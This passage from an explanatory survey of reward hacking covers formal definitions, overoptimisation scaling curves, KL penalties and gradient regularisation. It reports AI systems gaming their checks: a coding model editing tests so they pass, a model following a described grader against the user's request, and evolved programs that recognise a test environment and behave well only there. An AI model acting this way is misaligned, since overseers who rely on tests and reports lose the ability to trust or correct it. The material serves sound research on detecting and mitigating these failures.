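This definition classifies the five cases the same way as the informal one. It also counts nearly every other proxy as hackable, including ones that misrank only two policies with almost equal true rewards, or two policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues accepted that their definition is arguably too strict and stressed that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. For example, a policy that solved climate change might score badly at washing dishes, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across it. The theorem is a good reason to stop looking for a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation, but it does not predict how often training will go wrong.

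### Worse than the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that separates reasonable proxies from absurd ones. For example, optimising the negative of the true reward makes the true reward fall, but nobody would choose that as a proxy. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. They represent this pattern with a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning.

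Let p and t be the proxy and true reward for one action in one situation. A reasonable proxy must satisfy

average of [(p − p̄)/σ_p] × [(t − t̄)/σ_t] = r > 0

where the averages p̄ and t̄ and the standard deviations σ_p and σ_t all refer to what happens under the reference policy. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy ends up with a lower average true reward than the reference policy.

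One test used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The median true reward over five training runs was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the reference policy. In a language-model test, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, which fell from 16.4 to 9.2. The same pattern appeared in a pandemic simulator, an insulin-dosing task and a simple grid world. Most of these tasks were already known examples of reward hacking, so the tests show that the definition covers agreed cases, but not how it handles disputed ones.

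Even when the proxy and the true objective correlate almost perfectly under the reference policy, a policy far from it can exploit the proxy. When the throwing machine's mean speed is 9.9 metres per second, it almost never throws at the wall, so the switch's readings match the true hits and r is almost exactly 1. A policy that always threw at the wall would score far higher on the proxy but put no balls in the bin. The proxy is therefore hackable, although policy-gradient training that started at 9.9 would stay there and never reach that policy.

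Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound that shows how the protection runs out. If ΔP and ΔT are the changes in average proxy and true reward from the reference policy to the new one, then

ΔT/σ_t ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP/σ_p − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from those of the reference policy. With r = 1 the second term disappears, and a gain on the proxy is a real gain. Otherwise the guarantee weakens as the new policy moves away from the reference policy. The theorem does not apply if the new policy does things the reference policy never does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) note in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the correlation does not constrain the rewards in those cases.

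The table compares the definitions on the five cases. For the last column, it assumes a plausible reference policy in each case.

| Case | Easy solution against the designer's intent? | Hackable pair of rewards? | True reward below the reference policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circles for points | Yes | Yes | Yes, compared with human players |
| Creatures fall over | Yes | Yes | Probably not, compared with random creatures |
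| Program returns an empty list | Yes | Yes | Yes, compared with the original program |
| Coding model edits tests | Yes | Yes | Only if it solves fewer tasks than before |
| Proxy adds a constant | No | No | No |

The disagreements arise where the system had little true reward to lose. Random creatures hardly walk, so a creature that falls over does no worse than they do. The boat's entry would also change if the reference policy were an untrained one that never finished a race.

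The coding model is a more important example. Suppose it solves 40 of 100 tasks before training. After training it solves 60 and edits the tests on the other 40. Its proxy reward has risen from 40 to 100 and its true reward from 40 to 60, so no reward hacking has occurred under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But anyone who relies on the test results will accept 40 broken programs. Wahi reports a real case in which the true reward didn't fall either. A change to a language model's instructions copied an automatic judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of the model's explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1 to 80 per cent. The model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

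Each definition suits a different decision. An engineer choosing between a trained model and its predecessor needs to know whether the true reward has fallen. Someone checking individual pieces of work needs to find each exploit, even if the model has improved overall.

### Overfitting, wrong goals and tampering

An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones because it has learned accidents of a limited sample. More examples from the same source would help it, but more races would only make the boat better at circling. Amodei and colleagues make the same distinction. A wrong objective leads to bad results even with perfect learning and unlimited data, whereas other failures come from a right objective and poor data. An engineer can tell the two apart by scoring the system on new cases with the same measure. An overfitted model's score drops, but a system that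 exploits its objective keeps its high score until someone applies a different measure.

Exploiting an objective is harder to distinguish from overfitting when the proxy is itself a trained model. A reward model's errors may come from overfitting to a limited set of human judgements, and a policy that exploits those errors therefore exploits the reward model's overfitting.

A system can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and during training it collected every coin, as its designers wanted. The fault appears only when someone moves the coin, and then the agent's reward drops too, whereas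 in an exploit the reward stays high while the task goes undone.

One anecdote from Lehman and colleagues falls between these categories. Researchers wanted to evolve networks that learned during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do the opposite of whatever had last earned it a reward. More sequences of the same kind would have contained the same pattern, so this was not ordinary overfitting. If the objective is the rule that rewards eating food and punishes eating poison, it was correct, and the networks learned the wrong thing from it. If the objective also includes the order in which the objects appeared, networks could get a top score without learning anything about the objects, and they exploited it. Lehman and colleagues classify the case as a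 misspecified objective. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem under either definition.

Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes it from reward gaming, in which the reward function is intact but gives a high reward to unwanted behaviour. The boat and the empty list are examples of gaming. GenProg also produced a case of tampering in another experiment, where a program's score depended on how closely its output matched a target stored in a file. One evolved program deleted the target files, and the scoring function then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors, so selection could no longer favour one over another.

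A coding model that edits its tests is tampering if those tests determine its reward. If it leaves the tests alone but writes a program that works only on the inputs they use, it is gaming. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise any change to the test files, and they treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because write-protecting the test files prevents the model from editing them but doesn't prevent it from writing a program that works only on the tested inputs.

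### Must the system know about the flaw?

Most of the cases above don't require anyone to have noticed a weakness, although the word "exploit" suggests it. The throwing machine can end up throwing at the wall even though its policy is a single number, its mean speed, which can't contain any information about a faulty switch. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution has no foresight either, and Wahi makes the same point about language models. If training or selection keeps favouring outputs with high scores, outputs that score well because of the evaluator's mistakes become more common, whether or not anything in the system represents those mistakes.

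A system can react to being tested even if it has no understanding of the test's purpose. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to prevent mutations that sped up their copying. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant at first and then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. When Ofria made the inputs match those of the normal environment, the programs evolved to do the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

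Trial and error can explain an exploit only if the system or its ancestors were rewarded for trying it or something similar. An exploit that works on the first encounter with a new evaluator needs another explanation. Højmark and colleagues give an example from a version of a model from late in its training. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. It could act on the grading rule only because it had read a description of it.

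A model is reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that graders reward one style of code while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should write different code. In one open model, the difference was 33 percentage points before Redwood Research trained it to reward-hack and 86 points afterwards. In a second model, which had learned to hack less strongly, the difference changed far less.

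This is evidence that hacking and representing the grader can occur together, but Højmark and colleagues point out that neither implies the other. A model may have learned a fixed habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about rewards. Conversely, a model that represents its grader may behave well because it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

The difference affects what happens after the flaw is repaired. Once the model can no longer skip the tests, the fixed habit stops earning reward, and further training should weaken it. A model that acts on beliefs about its grader may look for another flaw, or behave well only where it expects a check. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against such a model's misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about what earns reward.

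## What happens as a proxy is optimised harder

For almost any proxy, some change to the policy would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. But training may never make that change, and moderate training on an imperfect proxy often raises the true reward. Researchers look for the point where it stops helping by plotting the true reward against how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

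### KL divergence

The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and a new policy π, it is

KL = sum over all answers y of π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

KL divergence is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a policy has two possible answers and the probability of the first rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.51 nats. The opposite change gives 0.37 nats, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

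Making a rare answer common takes relatively few nats of KL divergence from the starting policy. A policy that always gives an answer it used to give once in a thousand attempts has moved by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If it used to give the answer once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8 nats, only twice as large. If the starting policy never gave the answer, the divergence is infinite.

For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change in probabilities. Its square root, written d below, therefore behaves more like a distance.

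### Best-of-n selection

A proxy can influence a model's answers without any training. In best-of-n selection, the model produces n answers to the same prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation of the proxy.

To find the KL divergence, rank all the model's possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. All n answers fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's position has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density. Since the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n,

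KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The calculation assumes that every individual answer is very unlikely. If a model has only two answers, both equally likely, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however large n is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound.

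### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Many language models are trained on a proxy that is itself a trained model. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Checking whether people still like the results after heavy optimisation would take a very large number of further comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using another model in place of the people.

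Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning with PPO. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

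Measured from the starting policy's average, the gold scores closely followed two formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it fades.

For best-of-n, the slope of R is a − 2bd, so R peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d, so R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals bd.

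For example, let a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. These numbers are invented.

| n | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. For reinforcement learning, if a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.48 when d = e², or about 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55 nats.

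Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at the starting point. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed an extra constant.

As in the invented numbers, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect. KL grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n selection, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. A KL value that is safe for one method is therefore weak evidence of what is safe for another. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

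Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data.

They assumed that the true rewards of different answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy at KL divergence K can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The best choice of t turns this limit into σ√(2K), which explains why the early gain grows with the square root of KL. A second limit comes from the data. With M comparisons, the gain is at most

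σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further movement away from the starting policy brings little benefit.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raised √(ln M) by only 40 per cent. With noise-free labels, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in ln M was almost as good, so the sharply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The tests used best-of-n selection and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, not reinforcement learning.

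In all these experiments, the gold score comes from a model, which can be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 it selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000 it selected a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the right answer. The experiments therefore measure the gap between two reward models, but not any additional gap between the gold model and people's judgements.

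### Why the true reward turns down

The simplest kind of proxy error is random noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both following bell curves with an average of zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average true reward is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an average true reward of 2. Selecting for high scores partly selects for positive noise, so the true reward is lower on average than the proxy score. But a higher proxy score still means a higher true reward on average, so this kind of noise alone can't make the true reward curve turn down.

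Gao and colleagues think the decline came mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, for which the rule no longer holds.

If that is the cause, collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of k rounds of reinforcement learning, each with a new reward model and covering a distance of d/k. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is d(a − b ln d + b ln k), which is bd ln k more than from a single round covering distance d. They did not test these assumptions.

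The true reward can also start to fall when the proxy's error follows the same simple rule everywhere. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, explains this geometrically. It treats policies as points in a solid region, as the proof by Skalse and colleagues does, and its explanation depends on the region having flat faces.

Suppose an assistant answers the question with probability x and, separately, adds background information with probability y. The proxy reward is x + 0.2y, but readers find the background distracting, so the true reward is x − 0.2y. Starting from x = y = 0, the steepest way to raise the proxy increases y by 0.2 for every unit of x. Both rewards rise until x reaches 1, where y is 0.2 and the true reward is 0.96. Since x can't exceed 1, the only way to raise the proxy further is to add more background. When y reaches 1, the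 proxy reward has risen to 1.2 and the true reward has fallen to 0.8.

A designer can also use the geometry to decide when to stop. In this example, the two rewards increase fastest in directions about 23 degrees apart. Suppose the designer knows this angle but not which way the true reward deviates from the proxy. Any movement within 67 degrees (90 − 23) of the proxy's direction is then certain to raise the true reward. Once x has reached 1, the remaining movement is 79 degrees from the proxy's direction, so a cautious designer stops there because the true reward is no longer certain to rise.

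Stopping early can mean missing reward that further optimisation would have gained. If readers valued the background and the true reward were x + 0.6y, its direction would also be within 23 degrees of the proxy's, and the same rule would stop at a true reward of 1.12, although 1.6 was available. In simulated tasks, Karwowski and colleagues found that their early-stopping rule prevented the decline in every case but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the task.

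### How many times can the curve turn?

A single peak would make the best amount of optimisation much easier to find. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied when this happens for best-of-n and similar methods. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at position u in the proxy's ranking. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

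f(n) = average of r(u) when u has density n uⁿ⁻¹

As n grows, the density shifts steadily towards the top of the ranking. The theorem requires this shift and a related condition on how the density changes with n. Under these conditions, f has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward.

That conclusion does not hold for every r. Suppose r is 1 for the lowest 37 per cent of the ranking, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 from there to the 99.99th, and 0 above that. Then f is 0.38 at n = 1, 0.09 at n = 10, 0.90 at n = 1,000 and almost 0 at n = 100,000, so it turns twice. But if r has at most one turning point, so does f. For a smooth r, the slope of f is an average of the slope of r, r′(u), with positive weights that shift towards higher u as n grows. If r′ changes sign only once, the slope of f can't change sign more than once.

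With that extra condition, four shapes are possible.

| Name | True reward from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

The first part of a two-part curve may not be visible, because n can't be less than 1. If r turns down very low in the ranking, for instance, selection does harm from the start. ("Grokking" here refers only to the late improvement, not to delayed generalisation.)

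Even when a proxy is right about almost all answers, the true reward can peak early. Suppose we sample n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let u be an answer's proxy percentile, scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the true reward equals u for the lowest 95 per cent of answers and is zero for the top 5 per cent, which the proxy overrates. The expected true reward is then f(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. It rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to 0.62 at n = 4, then falls to 0.07 at n = 50. If the proxy overrates only the top 1 per cent, the best n is about 10. In general, the best n is roughly one divided by the square root of the share of answers that the proxy overrates.

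In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy wrong about the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They compared best-of-n with a softer method, which picks one of the n answers at random but gives higher-scoring answers better odds. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 per cent, the softer method, with well-chosen odds, raised the true reward by about 10 per cent once n reached about 50. They also tested small trained reward models as proxies, using a larger one as the true reward. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and in others the proxy was so poor that it was best not to select at all.

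The tuning method finds the peak by solving for the point where f stops rising. It needs true rewards for a sample of answers, which it uses once for calibration. The proxy scores alone can't locate the peak because they rise both before and after it.

### When a KL penalty helps

Reinforcement learning on a reward model often includes a KL penalty. Training then maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL

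where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can take any form, the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to one.

The penalty discourages rare answers, but it may not discourage an exploit enough. Suppose the exploit has a starting probability of one in a thousand and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. With β = 0.1, the penalised optimum multiplies the exploit's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 96 per cent. With β = 0.5, its probability stays below 1 per cent, but the same penalty also suppresses a correct answer that is equally rare and earns the same reward.

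In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given KL, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The proxy score was higher, so the gap between the two scores was larger. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. (Gradient regularisation, which favours policies at which the reward has a small slope, is a rival to the KL penalty.)

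*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that how well a KL penalty works depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting policy. If the errors are light-tailed, the optimal policy's true usefulness can increase without limit as the penalty weakens.

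Suppose a policy keeps its usual behaviour 999 times in a thousand, and otherwise gives answers with very large proxy errors, from a group that originally had a total probability of 10⁻¹². The KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, because the large logarithm applies to so few answers. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest errors at that level of rarity are around 7, and the average proxy reward rises by about 0.007. If the chance of an error larger than x is instead 1/x², the errors in that group exceed a million, and the average proxy reward rises by more than 1,000. In this second case, choosing even rarer answers and giving them less often can increase the average proxy reward without limit while KL shrinks towards zero.

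Kwa and colleagues searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found that the tails of the score distributions looked light. They warned that future sources of reward might be heavy-tailed, because such distributions are common in practice.

A score with a fixed maximum, such as the share of tests passed, can't make unlimited errors if the true reward is bounded too. Wahi gives a bound for this case. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width W, moving by KL can increase the average error by at most

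W × √(KL/2)

The bound is a tenth of W at 0.02 nats and rises to W at 2 nats, where it no longer rules anything out. By the formula above, best-of-n reaches 2 nats at about n = 20. Limits on KL therefore give strong guarantees only for small changes in behaviour.

### Near and far exploits

Wahi tests the natural assumption that a policy becomes more likely to exploit its proxy as it moves further from its starting point. The test compares three ways to optimise a language-model system: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. If the assumption holds, changing the weights would seem the most dangerous, since it can change behaviour the most.

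Wahi's counterexample has three outputs, each with a starting probability of one third. None has any true reward, but the proxy mistakenly gives the second output a reward of 1. A policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has moved 0.280 nats from the starting policy, and its proxy reward has fallen from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy with probabilities 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 has moved 0.013 nats, and its proxy reward has risen to 0.40. The second policy exploits the proxy more, although it has moved less, because it has moved towards the output that the proxy wrongly rewards.

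A larger example has five outputs and a starting true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare outputs, best-of-n first raises the true reward to 0.68, at n = 8, and then lowers it towards 0.10. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, the true reward falls from the start. Optimising within a restricted family of policies, meant to represent changes to a prompt, ends with a true reward of 0.60 under the first proxy but 0.04 under the second. So keeping a system close to its starting behaviour protects it only if the exploits are far from that behaviour.

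These calculations use invented probabilities and don't test language models. They disprove a universal ranking of the three methods, but they don't show which is safest in practice. The number of words changed in a prompt is also a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change, because a one-line instruction can have more effect than a long addition.

### Capability thresholds

The curves so far describe one system under increasing pressure, but making the system more capable can also make new exploits possible. If the throwing machine's motor can't exceed 13 metres per second, no throw is fast enough to trip the switch from the wall, and its readings are accurate. Replacing the motor with one that reaches 17 metres per second leaves both rewards unchanged but allows the exploit. Data from the weaker motor would not show that this could happen.

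In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied agents trained on faulty rewards in four simulated environments. They varied model size, training time, observation noise and how finely the agents could control their actions. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply.

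Gao and colleagues did not see this when they made the policy larger. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two model sizes are too few to rule out a threshold, and the larger model may have had no new abilities that the reward model would mistakenly reward.

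A smooth curve fitted to weaker models may continue to hold for stronger ones if extra capability only makes them better at the behaviour the weaker models already show, but it may fail without warning if extra capability makes a new exploit possible. Gao and colleagues expected that their own formulas might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy. Pan and colleagues proposed monitoring each policy for unusual behaviour instead of relying on extrapolation, and tested several simple detectors.

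### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues makes every useful proxy look dangerous because it covers all possible policies. Liu and colleagues instead ask which policy is best if the designer knows only how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Their method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that fits this correlation.

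Let r be the correlation, and rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² measure how far its situations and actions have moved, as in the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. The worst possible average true reward is

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The first term is the part of the proxy gain that the correlation guarantees. The second is a penalty for moving further than the proxy gain requires.

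With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed true reward is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the worst case falls to −0.24, which is below the reference policy. If χ² is 1, there is no penalty and the guarantee is 0.8. In a single decision, a policy can avoid the penalty by changing each action's probability by a percentage proportional to how far its proxy score is above or below average. For example, an action one standard deviation above average could become 10 per cent likelier, and an action two standard deviations above average 20 per cent likelier. The average true reward then rises by exactly 0.1 × r standard deviations. In longer tasks, where each action affects later situations, this adjustment may be impossible.

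This partly answers the pessimistic theorem. Optimising even a hackable proxy can guarantee an improvement if the policy changes in the right way and not too much. The guarantee requires knowing the correlation and keeping the policy within situations and actions that the reference policy covers.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same five kinds of task as Laidlaw and colleagues, and compared it with that group's earlier method, which subtracts a χ² penalty from the proxy reward. The new method had better worst-case rewards and competitive rewards under the true objective. The worst-case comparison somewhat favours the new method, which was built to maximise worst-case reward. Some of the earlier method's weakness came from poor estimates of how far the policy had moved from the reference policy. Better estimates improved its worst-case results and reduced its visits to situations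 the reference policy had not encountered.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. This rules out many implausible worst cases and shows which features a policy might be neglecting. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward included features that were missing during training.

The correlation is hard to choose in practice, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled method exists yet. They tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. Some trained policies still visited situations that the reference policy never did. Liu and colleagues excluded these cases from the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately.

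## Are exploits narrow peaks of the reward?

Gradients and curvature describe the proxy reward, so on their own they can't show whether a high score comes from doing the task. They might help if exploits had a typical shape. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy that hacks its reward has often reached a sharp maximum of the proxy, so training that avoids sharp maxima should avoid many exploits.

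### From a small gradient to an accurate proxy

Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a penalty from the average proxy reward J. Training maximises

J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient (the gradient norm) and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the direction that lowers the penalty, the training procedure computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one maths experiment, this raised the time for an update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

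The gradient is zero at the top of every smooth peak, sharp or flat. But the slope steepens quickly around a sharp peak, and noisy updates keep moving the policy off the top. The penalty therefore favours flat peaks.

The argument then moves from parameters to answers. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the policy draws each answer from a bell curve of fixed width around a mean, as the throwing machine draws its speeds. They also assume that the proxy is smooth, so that its slope changes by at most c per unit of distance between answers. Suppose that, at a flat maximum, the mean answer can move a distance D in any direction at a cost of at most h in average reward. Let Z be the random deviation of a sampled answer from the mean, and let

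G = h/D + cD/2 + c × (average of ‖Z‖)

If K/δ is greater than G, the chance that two sampled answers lie within δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K is at most

2 × P(‖Z‖ > (K/δ − G)/c)

For example, suppose the answers are single numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let c = 1, D = 0.1 and h = 0.005. Then at most 0.3 per cent of pairs of answers both lie within 0.1 of each other and differ in proxy reward by more than 0.05.

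Such sharp pairs matter if the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Two answers within δ of each other then differ in true reward by at most Lδ, so if K is larger than that, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. The second proposition turns this into a number. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A reward model's loss is the average of −ln of the probability it gives to the preferred answer. Compared with the true reward, the proxy's extra loss is at least

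2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × (probability of a sharp pair)

If K = 2, Lδ = 0.2 and a tenth of all pairs are sharp, the extra loss is at least 0.022. For comparison, random guessing has a loss of 0.69.

### Flat regions that are wrong

The second proposition shows that sharp pairs guarantee some error, but it gives only a lower limit, so a reward model without sharp pairs can still be inaccurate. For example, a reward model that adds a small bonus for every extra word produces no sharp pairs, because answers of similar length get similar bonuses, yet it can reward any amount of padding. Verbosity is therefore a plausible broad exploit, though Ackermann and colleagues did not test it. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out regions where the proxy reward is flat but wrong, and that gradient regularisation could even cause reward hacking when the proxy has such regions.

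The throwing machine's switch is such a proxy. Here the exploit, throwing at the wall, is a broader peak than the task of aiming for the bin. Shifting the mean by half a metre per second cuts the hit rate of the best policy that aims for the bin from 23 to about 14 per cent. The same shift makes practically no difference for a policy that throws at the wall with a mean of 17.

The first proposition also relies less on flatness than it seems to. With a single prompt, the slope of the average reward is zero at an exact maximum, so G reduces to its last term. In the example above, the limit on sharp pairs then falls from 0.3 per cent to about 0.005 per cent, whatever the values of D and h. This lower limit depends on the policy's noise and on c, which is a fixed property of the proxy in the proof. A narrow spike in the proxy would make c large, so a proof that let c vary between regions might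 support the claim better.

The argument is also harder to apply to language models, because it requires a way to measure the distance between answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring closeness in meaning, for instance through the model's hidden states. But "the total is 41" and "the total is 42" are close on most such measures, and only one of them can be right. On a maths problem, even a perfect checker would give very different rewards to many pairs of similar answers, and under the argument these differences would count as errors. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this objection, so for maths their case depends on their experiments.

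### Summaries and reference resets

The first experiments trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying the true reward. They used reference resets, a method in which the KL penalty holds the policy near a recent copy of itself instead of its starting point. Training replaces the copy with the current policy about every 200 updates.

After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the norm fell, as did the proxy's loss on the policy's current answers and the policy's sharpness, measured as the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to its parameters. Resets improved the results for three of four models. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.2 per cent with a fixed KL penalty to 78.1 per cent with resets.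 Two other models gained 8 and 16 percentage points, and the fourth lost half a point.

Loosening the penalty does not seem to fully explain why resets help. In theory, k rounds with resets have the same best policy as one round with a penalty k times weaker. But neither a weaker penalty nor one that weakened during training matched the resets. The proxy rewards were similar, as expected from the theory, but the true reward was much higher with resets. The path of training therefore affects the result, which fits the flatness explanation. It also fits a simpler explanation that Ackermann and colleagues mention, in which each new reference keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already worked well.

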